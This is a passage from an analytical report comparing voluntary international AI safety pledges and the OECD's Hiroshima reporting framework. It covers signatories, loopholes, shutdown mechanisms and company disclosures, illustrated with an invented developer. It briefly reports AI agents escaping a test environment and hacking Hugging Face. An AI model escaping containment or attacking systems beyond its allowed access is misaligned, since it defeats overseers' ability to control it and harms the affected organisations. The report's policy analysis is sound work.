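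The most concrete promise is that developers will have fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Pledges about release tend not to cover that stage, and including it was timely because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July. The promise doesn't oblige developers to use the mechanisms, so Corvane could install an excellent one and have no rule about when to use it. The promise is also limited to operations within the developer's control, and a company that publishes its weights, as Mistral often does, can't shut down other people's copies.

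In a sentence that reads almost like law, the signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. This requires nothing of developers in countries that have no such standards, and developers in countries with demanding standards probably have to follow them anyway.

On incidents, the signatories mostly commit to further discussion. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The governments make a firmer commitment on whistleblowers, to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others who raise concerns about systemic risks. An outside channel of this kind might have helped staff at OpenAI. Six weeks earlier, Duball reports, The New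 York Times had described how they raised security concerns that went unheeded months before the Hugging Face hack.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026, and confidential talks continued through the autumn. The Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts discussions on international affairs, ran the talks and announced the outcome on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

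Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings of all ten principles. They cover AI's contribution to progress, service to people and the environment, accountable power, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education. They also call for human accountability where the stakes are highest and for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. The one aimed most directly at frontier developers, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", is hard to disagree with but specifies no test that an engineer could run. The headings are followed by practical implications, such as the ability to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions on health or justice, which resemble a digital rights charter more than a frontier safety pledge.

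It isn't clear that any company signed the principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation refers only to "participants from" those companies and Amazon, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text lists no signatories. If the companies only took part in discussions, Google could release a reckless model next year and say that its staff had helped draft the principles but the company had never committed to them.

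Thesis9 argues that the principles will at least give journalists and campaigners something to quote. Statements by executives might be more useful to them. When George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles, he said that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". That statement is more specific than the principle about prudence, and it can be attributed to him by name.

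Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles too, but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The foundation says the principles offer values and limits for judging choices, and are not meant as a system of regulation (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

### Who signed, and what the signatures cover

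Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four of the main pledges. The table includes companies that joined a pledge after its launch.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Joint Commitment 2026 | Paris 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Took part |
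| Nvidia | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Took part |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Not named |
| xAI | No | Signed | Signed | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Took part |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | No | No | Took part |
| Cohere | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Not named |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed | No | Signed | Not named |
| Zhipu AI | No | Signed | No | No | Not named |
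| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No | Not named |

A missing signature isn't necessarily a refusal, because the hosts decide whom to invite, and the Joint Commitment was an American project from the start. Still, Google, Meta and xAI never made the shutdown promise in Paris, and the United States, where all three are based, didn't sign either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the Chinese companies that make leading open-weight models, signed none of the pledges, so the pledges don't set a common minimum standard for frontier developers.

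The pledges also differ in how easily outsiders could catch a company breaking them:

| Pledge | Precision | Deadlines | Outside review | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023 | Moderate: names risks to test for, but no failing result | None | Independent experts help to test models | None |
| Seoul 2024 | Uneven: requires thresholds, but companies set them | One, in February 2025 | Companies explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | None |
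| Joint Commitment 2026 | High on who checks, low on what counts as safe | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An external auditor assesses the controls | None announced |
| Paris 2026 | Low to moderate: shutdown is the clearest item | None | Independent evaluators, where appropriate | None |
| Dumfries House 2026 | Very low | None | None specified | None |

The Seoul pledge and the Joint Commitment would work better together. In Seoul, companies promised to define how much risk is too much, but didn't arrange for anyone to check. The six companies that made the Joint Commitment in Washington promised to hire auditors, but didn't set risk thresholds for them to use. All six have also signed the Seoul pledge, so the auditors could test each company's controls against the thresholds it has already promised to set, although neither the September accord nor the December timetable requires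 this.

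## How the instruments borrow from and compete with one another

Governments that write non-binding AI texts often reuse sentences from earlier ones, so readers can follow a norm from text to text and see where negotiators made it more precise or loosened it. Governments also compete over where to negotiate, and the United States, China and a group of smaller countries now favour different forums.

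### Shared wording

The OECD's member governments adopted the OECD AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The Principles cover five values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They also include five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills.

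The G7 wrote that its 2023 Guiding Principles "build on the existing OECD AI Principles". In the OECD's text, AI systems should be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle" and should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. The G7 used both phrases in the Hiroshima Code to describe what a developer's tests should achieve.

The OECD's text was less useful for frontier models because it doesn't list dangerous capabilities to test for. For such a list, the G7 seems to have used the pledge that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Both texts list risks for developers to consider, including that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development and that models could copy themselves or "self-replicate". The part of the Code most useful to engineers therefore closely follows a list that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others had already accepted.

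Some language from the G7's Code reached the UN General Assembly five months later in resolution 78/265, whose draft all seven G7 countries sponsored. Both texts call for "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", such as watermarking, where technically feasible. The United States helped to write the Code and then led the resolution, so American officials probably took the phrase from one to the other. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appears in both the Code's opening sentence and the resolution's title, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because the phrase was common in Washington at the time.

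The sources of the Global Digital Compact are harder to trace. In it, states promise to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, but this language resembles almost every other instrument's as well as the OECD's. They name the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, as an example of a relevant framework, probably because nearly every country belongs to UNESCO, while the OECD has 38 members. When the UN General Assembly set up its Panel and Dialogue in 2025, it recalled only its own resolutions, including the one that contains the Compact.

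The governments and companies behind the Paris Declaration credited a different set of predecessors. In the version published by the Government of the Netherlands, they say that work towards cooperation had gone forward through:

- the Hiroshima process
- the company commitments from Seoul
- a G7 meeting on AI at Evian
- the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026
- the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched that September

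The list includes no General Assembly resolution and omits Washington's Joint Commitment, although Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the latter six weeks earlier. The Declaration's title isn't settled, since the French president's office, the Élysée, published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

### Testing and incident reporting in five texts

Most of the texts include incident reporting and testing before release, so these norms are the easiest to compare. This section uses the American Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as the national charter because it has the clearest wording on testing. The wording of the Call comes from the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

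| Text | Testing before release | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) | "pre-deployment testing" to show that systems are safe for "their intended use" | Publication of evaluations, but nothing specific on incidents |
| Hiroshima Code (October 2023) | "internal and independent external testing", "in particular before deployment" | "Work towards" the "reporting of incidents" among developers, governments and others |
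| UN resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | "testing, prevention and mitigation" of risks "prior to the deployment and use" of AI | "reporting by end-users and third parties" |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", with no stage specified | "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" |

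The G7's wording on testing was more exact than the Blueprint's, because it covered misuse and said who should test. The General Assembly's later version was vaguer, as might be expected of a text that 193 states had to accept. The Call has the strongest adjective, "mandatory", but uses it in a request for companies to develop safety protocols, so read literally, it would have each company make testing mandatory for itself. The leaders may have had legislation in mind, but they did not ask governments to pass any.

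In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation, but the signatories dropped the wording that it should happen before release. Corvane, the invented developer, could launch a model in March, bring in evaluators in May and still keep its promise. The Declaration is more specific about the evaluators, who should be qualified and independent, although the developers' promise on this point is still qualified by the word "appropriate", which appears twice in one sentence.

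The wording on incidents has improved more. In 2024 the Assembly was mainly thinking of users and outsiders who find a flaw in a released system. The Paris signatories describe reports between companies, between governments, and from companies to governments. They also mention "precursor signals of serious harm", which would include some near misses. If one of Corvane's agents broke out of a test environment and staff caught it before it reached anyone else's network, no user would have anything to report, but the escape could well count as a precursor signal.

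However, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information, and they set no deadline. British plans from the same month are more specific. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government wants an international agreement under which AI developers are "quick to report incidents". The same announcement describes a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that cut corners.

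### Who belongs to which club

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report from the UN's advisory body, examined seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD Principles, the G7's 2023 ministerial statement and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of them, and that only the G7 members were party to all seven.

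Being party to a declaration gives a country little influence over a developer, and many of the 118 countries had little or no AI industry. But their citizens also use frontier models, and their governments had no part in deciding what developers should test for.

The G7 responded by letting other countries join in. In May 2024, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in January 2026. CAIDP, an advocacy group that is a partner of the process, put the total at 66 by March on its *Hiroshima AI Process* page. Countries that join support a code they did not write, so the Friends Group does more to widen the Code's audience than to give other countries a say in its content.

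The process also has a Partners' Community of 38 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Bogen and colleagues, its role is to help governments implement the process and encourage developers to file reports with the OECD. Some of the companies the G7 addressed its Code to are therefore helping to promote it. This arrangement is useful for spreading the norm but less useful for criticising a company that ignores it.

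A company can file those reports only if it is based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation, which contains the Principles. China is in none of these groups, so DeepSeek and Moonshot could not file a report even if they followed every action in the Code.

At the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, the Norwegian state secretary Marte Ingul warned that "principles without implementation are decoration". She wanted the group to develop common tools and share what had failed (Ingul, 2026, *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*). Her examples were fraud, benefits decisions, medical assessments and hiring. Nearly all of the group's members have these problems, but very few of them could test a frontier model.

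### China's case and America's objections

China argues that rules for AI should come from the UN. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, supported UN talks on a new international institution, and opposed "exclusive groups". The 118 countries are the best evidence for this argument. The argument also suits China's interests, since China has no vote in the G7 or the OECD but can count on many friendly governments in the General Assembly. In July 2025 China also went outside the UN and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might be based in Shanghai.

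The United States has taken almost the opposite position. In 2026 it opposed both the UN's scientific panel and the Russian draft. Outside the UN, it had also refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, which China and about sixty other countries supported. Britain refused too, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

The US government has been more comfortable with the Hiroshima process. In June 2025, five months into President Trump's second term, G7 leaders meeting in Canada launched a plan, which CAIDP quotes, to use the process's outcomes "to foster trust". The US government therefore accepted a voluntary code with detailed advice on testing while it fought a UN panel that cannot ask anyone to carry out tests. It is more concerned about who runs the forum and where the process might lead than about the wording.

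| Forum or text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Adherent | Not an adherent |
| Hiroshima process | G7 member | Outside the G7 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Voted against the Panel's appointment | Supports a central role for the UN |
| Call for Control | Absent at launch | Absent at launch |
| Paris Declaration of November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| G20, where Britain wants its Manchester Compact | Member | Member |

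### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, issued the Call on 21 September 2026. They launched it at UN headquarters, and the UN Secretary-General welcomed it, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. The absentees included the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan, though other leaders could still add their names.

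The Call is less than a page long. It asks companies to test their models before release and give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

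The last request is the most ambitious. The Seoul pledge lets each company set its own thresholds, so a crossed threshold remains private unless the company announces it. Under the Call, a crossed threshold could prompt governments to meet. That would require somebody to set a common threshold and find out when a model had crossed it, and the leaders proposed only to "explore" the institution that might do so.

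Eriksen (2026) reports in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* that Norwegian experts called Støre's AI appeal toothless, and quotes Professor Morten Goodwin as saying that it has no real power. The same is true of all soft law. The more specific problem is that the countries with the most power over frontier developers had not signed the appeal.

The Call did influence another text very quickly, since the Paris signatories cited it seven weeks later. But they took over its themes in a weaker form:

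| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "mandatory" and before deployment | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Evaluators' access | "sufficient" to assess risks | In line with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| New international body | Explore creating an institution | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The obvious explanation is that companies signed the Paris text and would be expected to follow it, whereas the Call placed no burden on its signatories. The difference in governments may also be part of the explanation. Only five of the Call's twenty countries signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The Paris text is stronger in one respect, because the developers promised to have ways of shutting down their models, which the Call does not mention.

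### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a further agreement, this time through the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and India. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported the plan the day after the Call came out, with the British prime minister presenting his country as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham gave a parliamentary committee more detail about what he hopes will become the Manchester Compact. He wants agreement on four "guardrails":

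1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second and third are familiar from the Hiroshima Code and the Paris Declaration. A developer can easily agree to the first, keeping its models under control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and may not be adequate for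 much more capable systems.

In June 2019, G20 members, including China and the United States under Trump's first administration, endorsed AI principles drawn from those the OECD had adopted weeks earlier. This shows that the United States and China can agree on an AI text in the right forum. But the principles covered values such as fairness and accountability, and did not require developers to let inspectors examine their models. The G20 works by consensus, so any member that dislikes independent checks could withhold its agreement until the wording is weakened.

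Exact wording is more likely to come from the AI Security Institute, which is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. If those standards specify how to run a test and what counts as a failure, other governments could use them whether or not the G20 reaches an agreement. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Even so, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), his government is prioritising an international agreement over a dedicated domestic AI law.

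### Reinforcement, or a choice of the weakest

Overlapping texts can strengthen a norm. A developer that releases a frontier model without testing it would be going against the White House commitments, the Hiroshima Code, the UN resolution and the Seoul pledge, so it could not defend itself by saying that only one government or bloc expects testing. Shared wording also saves effort. Bogen and colleagues note that the designers of the OECD's reporting framework tried to keep it consistent with other systems so that global companies would not have to duplicate work.

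Governments have started to worry about overlap among these instruments. Three days after both countries signed the Paris Declaration, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to promote more "complementary and interoperable" AI governance and look for ways their initiatives could reinforce cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations, so the two governments are using one non-binding text to coordinate several others.

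Shaffer and Pollack are more pessimistic about overlap. They argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that powerful states use one forum's texts to undermine another's when those states disagree about who should gain from a rule. Their main example is genetically modified food. The United States relied on the World Trade Organization, whose rules favoured its exporters, while the EU promoted a biosafety treaty that gave more weight to precaution.

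AI governance has the same kind of rivalry, but so far the texts don't contradict one another much. No government has used a resolution or a code to tell developers to test less. The rivalry has mostly been over who takes part, which has made it harder for any one text to cover both American and Chinese developers.

Companies can still exploit the differences between instruments. Suppose Corvane has signed the Seoul pledge and the Paris Declaration, and its new model crosses a risk threshold and the company can't bring the risk back down. Under the Seoul pledge, it should stop. Its press office could instead announce that Corvane "acts in line with the Hiroshima Code and the Paris Declaration", neither of which clearly requires it to stop. That statement might be true, but signing a weaker text in November does not cancel a stronger promise made two years earlier, and a journalist who knows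 both texts could point this out.

The provisions that all the texts share are already weak, so a company doesn't need to seek out the weakest text. Most of the texts ask developers to test, to share information about problems and to involve outsiders in some way. The more demanding provisions tend to appear in only one pledge each. The Seoul pledge includes thresholds and a promise to stop, the Washington pledge calls for auditors with a start date, and the Paris pledge includes shutdown mechanisms. Google can avoid the shutdown provision by not signing in Paris, and Microsoft can avoid the auditors by not signing in Washington. The repeated requests for testing therefore leave developers little excuse for skipping tests altogether, but there is much less pressure on them to stop when a test goes badly.

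## What companies disclose under the Hiroshima reporting framework

No organisation signs the Hiroshima Code, so the closest thing to a list of its followers is the list of organisations that have completed the OECD's reporting framework, a questionnaire on how they apply the Code. G7 ministers asked the OECD in March 2024 to help them monitor the Code. CAIDP reports that twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft that summer, and the OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025, in time for the Paris AI Action Summit. The OECD's *Browse Reports* page lists the 60 reports it had published by 19 November 2026.

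### Thirty-nine questions and no verification

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, matches its questions to the Code's eleven actions and groups them into seven sections:

| Section | Questions | One thing the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you test whether a system is fit to leave development? |
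| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | How do you protect unreleased model weights? |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | Do you publish documents on your systems' abilities and limits? |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | How do you share information about incidents? |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | How can users tell that they are dealing with AI? |
| 6. Safety research | 4 | What research do you fund on security, bias and robustness? |
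| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support digital literacy? |

Almost every question takes a free-text answer of any length. The exception is a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks.

The OECD asks about practices much more than results. A developer has to explain how it tests its models and say whether it publishes test results elsewhere, but it doesn't have to report what its latest tests found. The OECD also doesn't ask what result would stop a launch.

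According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, organisations must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true.

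Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear, with their logos, on a list called the HAIP (Hiroshima AI Process) Brand. The OECD stresses that it does not endorse listed organisations' practices or certify that they comply with the Code. It may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting or whose actions prove inconsistent with its own report. Removal for such an inconsistency is the closest thing to a penalty in the Hiroshima process. But someone outside the OECD would normally have to discover the inconsistency, and most answers are too general for anyone to show that an organisation has contradicted them.

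### Version 2.0 and its turn towards smaller firms

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Participants had complained that the first version was long, repetitive and unclear about who should answer which questions. According to the OECD (2026), the new version lets model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems built by others) each focus on the questions relevant to their role. The form is shorter and more structured, covers AI agents, and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of writing their own descriptions.

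The revisions mainly aimed to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones. The OECD said in its press release that they extend the framework's reach "beyond large model developers". Wider reach is reasonable for a questionnaire about AI in general, because a company that buys AI services may want to know how a small supplier handles risk, but it does little to show how the largest developers test frontier models. The OECD still "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication, according to a disclaimer above the list of reports.

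More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete the new questionnaire. By 19 November, about 20 of them, a little over a third, had published a new report. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. They haven't necessarily broken their pledge, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Its 1 September deadline applied only to organisations that wanted to be in its next analysis. Fourteen organisations that aren't on the list of pledges, including Anthropic and Hitachi, also filed reports.

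The OECD published 35 reports between 2 October and 19 November 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in the first round, and nineteen from newcomers. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had produced none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so its government's encouragement probably mattered. The newcomers include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Criteo, an advertising company. Only one newcomer, Cohere, had signed the Seoul pledge for frontier developers. The OECD therefore broadened participation, but the new reports add very little about frontier models.

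The OECD has begun publishing its analysis of these reports as a series of blog posts. The first is *Inside AI risk management*, and the second, *Governing agentic AI*, is about how organisations govern AI agents.

### The frontier developers that have not reported

| Company | First round (2025) | Second round (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Reported |
| Google | 28 pages | Reported |
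| OpenAI | 30 pages | Reported |
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Reported |
| Amazon | 23 pages | Not by 19 November |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Not by 19 November |
| Meta | No report | Not by 19 November |
| xAI | No report | Not by 19 November |
| Nvidia | No report | Not by 19 November |

Amazon filed its only report on 31 October 2025, so its next one is now overdue under the OECD's annual reporting rule. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not eligible to report.

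Six of the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul pledge have filed a report. Five others could not file under the rules in force in January 2026 because they are based in China or the United Arab Emirates. The other nine could have filed but did not: IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung and xAI.

Meta and Mistral AI are the most surprising absentees because both belonged to the 17-organisation task force that advised the OECD on the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's members had filed a report by late 2025. This suggests that reputational pressure to report is weak, at least for companies as large as Meta. A missing report is not evidence of poor safety practices, since a developer can follow the Code without filing one.

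### What three studies found in the first round

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), written for the OECD, compares the practices that organisations described in the first 20 submissions, across each of the seven areas. According to the OECD's summary of the paper, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, large technology companies concentrated more on risks to society as a whole. Companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts rather than publicly. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few outside the big firms used watermarks or similar tools.

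The most relevant finding for frontier safety is that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Signatories to the Seoul pledge had committed to set such thresholds and to publish them by a deadline two months before most of the reports came in. The Hiroshima Code does not include thresholds, so it should not be credited for them.

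Twenty voluntary reports can't show that transparency "is becoming a norm, not an exception", as the summary concludes. A secretive company had no reason to fill in the questionnaire, and several of the best-known developers did not. The reports also hint at the influence of binding law. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, observed that organisations emphasised that EU legislation informed how they govern AI.

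*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with staff from 11 of the first 19 participating organisations about why they had taken part. The interviews took place in April and May 2025, lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, and were usually with the people who had drafted the reports. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Anthropic was among the eight organisations not interviewed. The researchers promised anonymity and asked people to speak for themselves, not for their employers, which should have made the answers franker than an official statement.

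Interviewees had written for five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business customers, the general public and their own colleagues. Some wanted to show governments that they were ready for regulation, while others wanted to reassure customers or attract graduates. Many were unsure how much detail to give and whether to describe particular models or company-wide policies. But some thought the vagueness was useful because it let very different organisations take part.

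The third study, by Bogen and colleagues, is the broadest and the most critical. The researchers, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read all 24 reports available by late November 2025. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, used it or followed it from civil society. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey doesn't represent the AI industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and one of the ten researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business.

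The 24 reports differed in almost every way that the researchers measured:

- **Country.** Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each.
- **Size.** Eighteen organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten.
- **Length.** The shortest report was 9 pages and the longest 60. Half were 17 pages or shorter, by the page counts in the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.
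- **Scope.** Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined those with details of particular models, and one mainly described specific models.
- **Point of view.** Eight wrote primarily as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else.

Readers may be unable to tell whether Google tests more thoroughly than a Japanese telecoms company, because one company may describe a model while the other describes a committee.

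Bogen and colleagues found that most answers, even relatively detailed ones, were "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these worked. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. These shortcomings were partly due to the questions, many of which in effect asked whether an organisation did something and invited little more than "yes".

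Corvane, the invented developer, could answer the question about testing with "We conduct internal and external red-teaming before every major release." That answer would be true whether Corvane followed its lawyers' minimal reading of the Code or its safety team's demanding one. If Corvane then halved its testing budget, it could repeat the same sentence in next year's report, and readers would not notice the cut.

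The companies that build the underlying models face the most public scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports, but the researchers found that some gave less detailed answers than other participants. They relied on documents they had already published, such as safety frameworks and system cards (reports on individual models).

### The same questions, answered by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities before they filed their first reports on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly answers the questions in full sentences, while Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly directs readers to its Transparency Hub, a website where the company describes its voluntary commitments.

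| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How do you define or classify risks, such as unreasonable ones? | Models with "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" ones need them before further development. The company also sorts risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable. | See the Hub's section on risk identification. |
| How do you protect model weights? | Only staff whose roles require access get it. The weights stay in secured infrastructure with real-time monitoring. | See the Hub's sections on cybersecurity and on risk assessment. |
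| How often do you review security? | Continuously, with an independent audit at least once a year. | Same reference |
| Do you have an insider threat programme? | Yes, with a dedicated team. | Same reference |

OpenAI's answer to the OECD on thresholds is much more readable but adds little to the company's Preparedness Framework, which was already public and is more precise. The framework describes, for example, what kind of help with biological weapons would put a model in the High category, while the answer only gives the names of the High and Critical levels. The answer does add a sorting of risks into three categories, but OpenAI doesn't say where the lines between them are, so a reader couldn't use these categories to predict whether the company would release a particular model.

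OpenAI's answer on security is more useful. OpenAI reports that a board committee oversees its security programme, outsiders audit it every year and a team looks for insider threats. Safety frameworks often give less detail about such arrangements, so it helps to have them in one place, although OpenAI took some of the technical material from a blog post. It does not name the auditors, report their findings or say whether anyone has ever stolen anything from it.

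Anthropic's answers to these questions add nothing about thresholds or security to what its published policies already say. In one of the few answers it wrote out in full, on staff training, Anthropic says that all employees learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join and hear regular updates at company-wide meetings.

Anthropic's use of one maintained website avoids the small inconsistencies that can arise when a company describes its security in four places. But websites change, so someone who follows Anthropic's 2025 references today will find the Hub's current text, which makes it hard to establish what the company claimed in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues raise this problem with links in general and recommend that companies put the information in the report itself, even if they have to copy and paste it. The OECD's requirement to answer every question doesn't prevent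 the problem, because a reference to another page counts as an answer.

OpenAI's longer report is not evidence that it was the safer company. In the report, OpenAI said that for advanced agents it used "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". Fifteen months later, its agents hacked Hugging Face. The statement may have been accurate when OpenAI made it, and the agents of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2025. But it didn't include the information readers needed to judge how well the monitoring worked, such as how often it had missed something in a test.

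### Internal benefits and public relations

The best argument for the framework is that filling in the questionnaire helps the organisation itself. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing the report had improved coordination between departments. Several participants told the OECD that it had clarified roles and helped technical, legal and executive teams talk to each other. This is plausible, because no single employee is likely to know how a company protects its model weights, filters its training data and handles copyright complaints. Whoever fills in the form has to ask around, and may discover that nobody is responsible for one of those jobs.

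The benefit is probably greatest for organisations new to managing AI risk. Several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that coordinating with internal departments and explaining the process to them had been a significant challenge. Other companies could answer mainly by rearranging information that was already public. Frontier developers seem more likely to belong to this second group, because they already had safety frameworks and staff to maintain them. Anthropic's report consists almost entirely of rearranged public information, and writing it seems unlikely to have changed much inside the company.

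Almost all the evidence for internal benefits also comes from people who had worked on the reports and had reason to think their time was well spent. Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents directly whether completing the framework had encouraged changes to internal policies, but did not publish how many answered yes. Neither they nor Ema and colleagues name a company that added a test, delayed a release or tightened its security because of the questionnaire. Better coordination could lead to such changes, but it is not itself a safety practice.

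The opposite worry is that the reports become advertising. Bogen and colleagues warn that readers and participants may come to see reporting as one more compliance task or "public relations exercise" if they don't know how companies carry out what they describe. They found that some smaller developers mixed real information with promotion. Participants are open about the commercial motive, as in Salesforce's post on the OECD's blog, titled *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*.

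A report written for commercial reasons can still be useful. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could reject one that won't explain how it tests for hacking risks, which would give the supplier a good reason to explain. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers should consider the quality of reports when awarding contracts. For that to work, buyers must be able to tell a good report from a bad one.

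When Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating reports and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The researchers came to agree that simple scores could do harm. A company that admits to a weakness might score lower than one that conceals it, and companies might start writing their reports to raise their scores. Length would be an especially bad measure, as OpenAI's report shows. The researchers would prefer to treat reports as "credit for transparency efforts" and leave audits to separate mechanisms.

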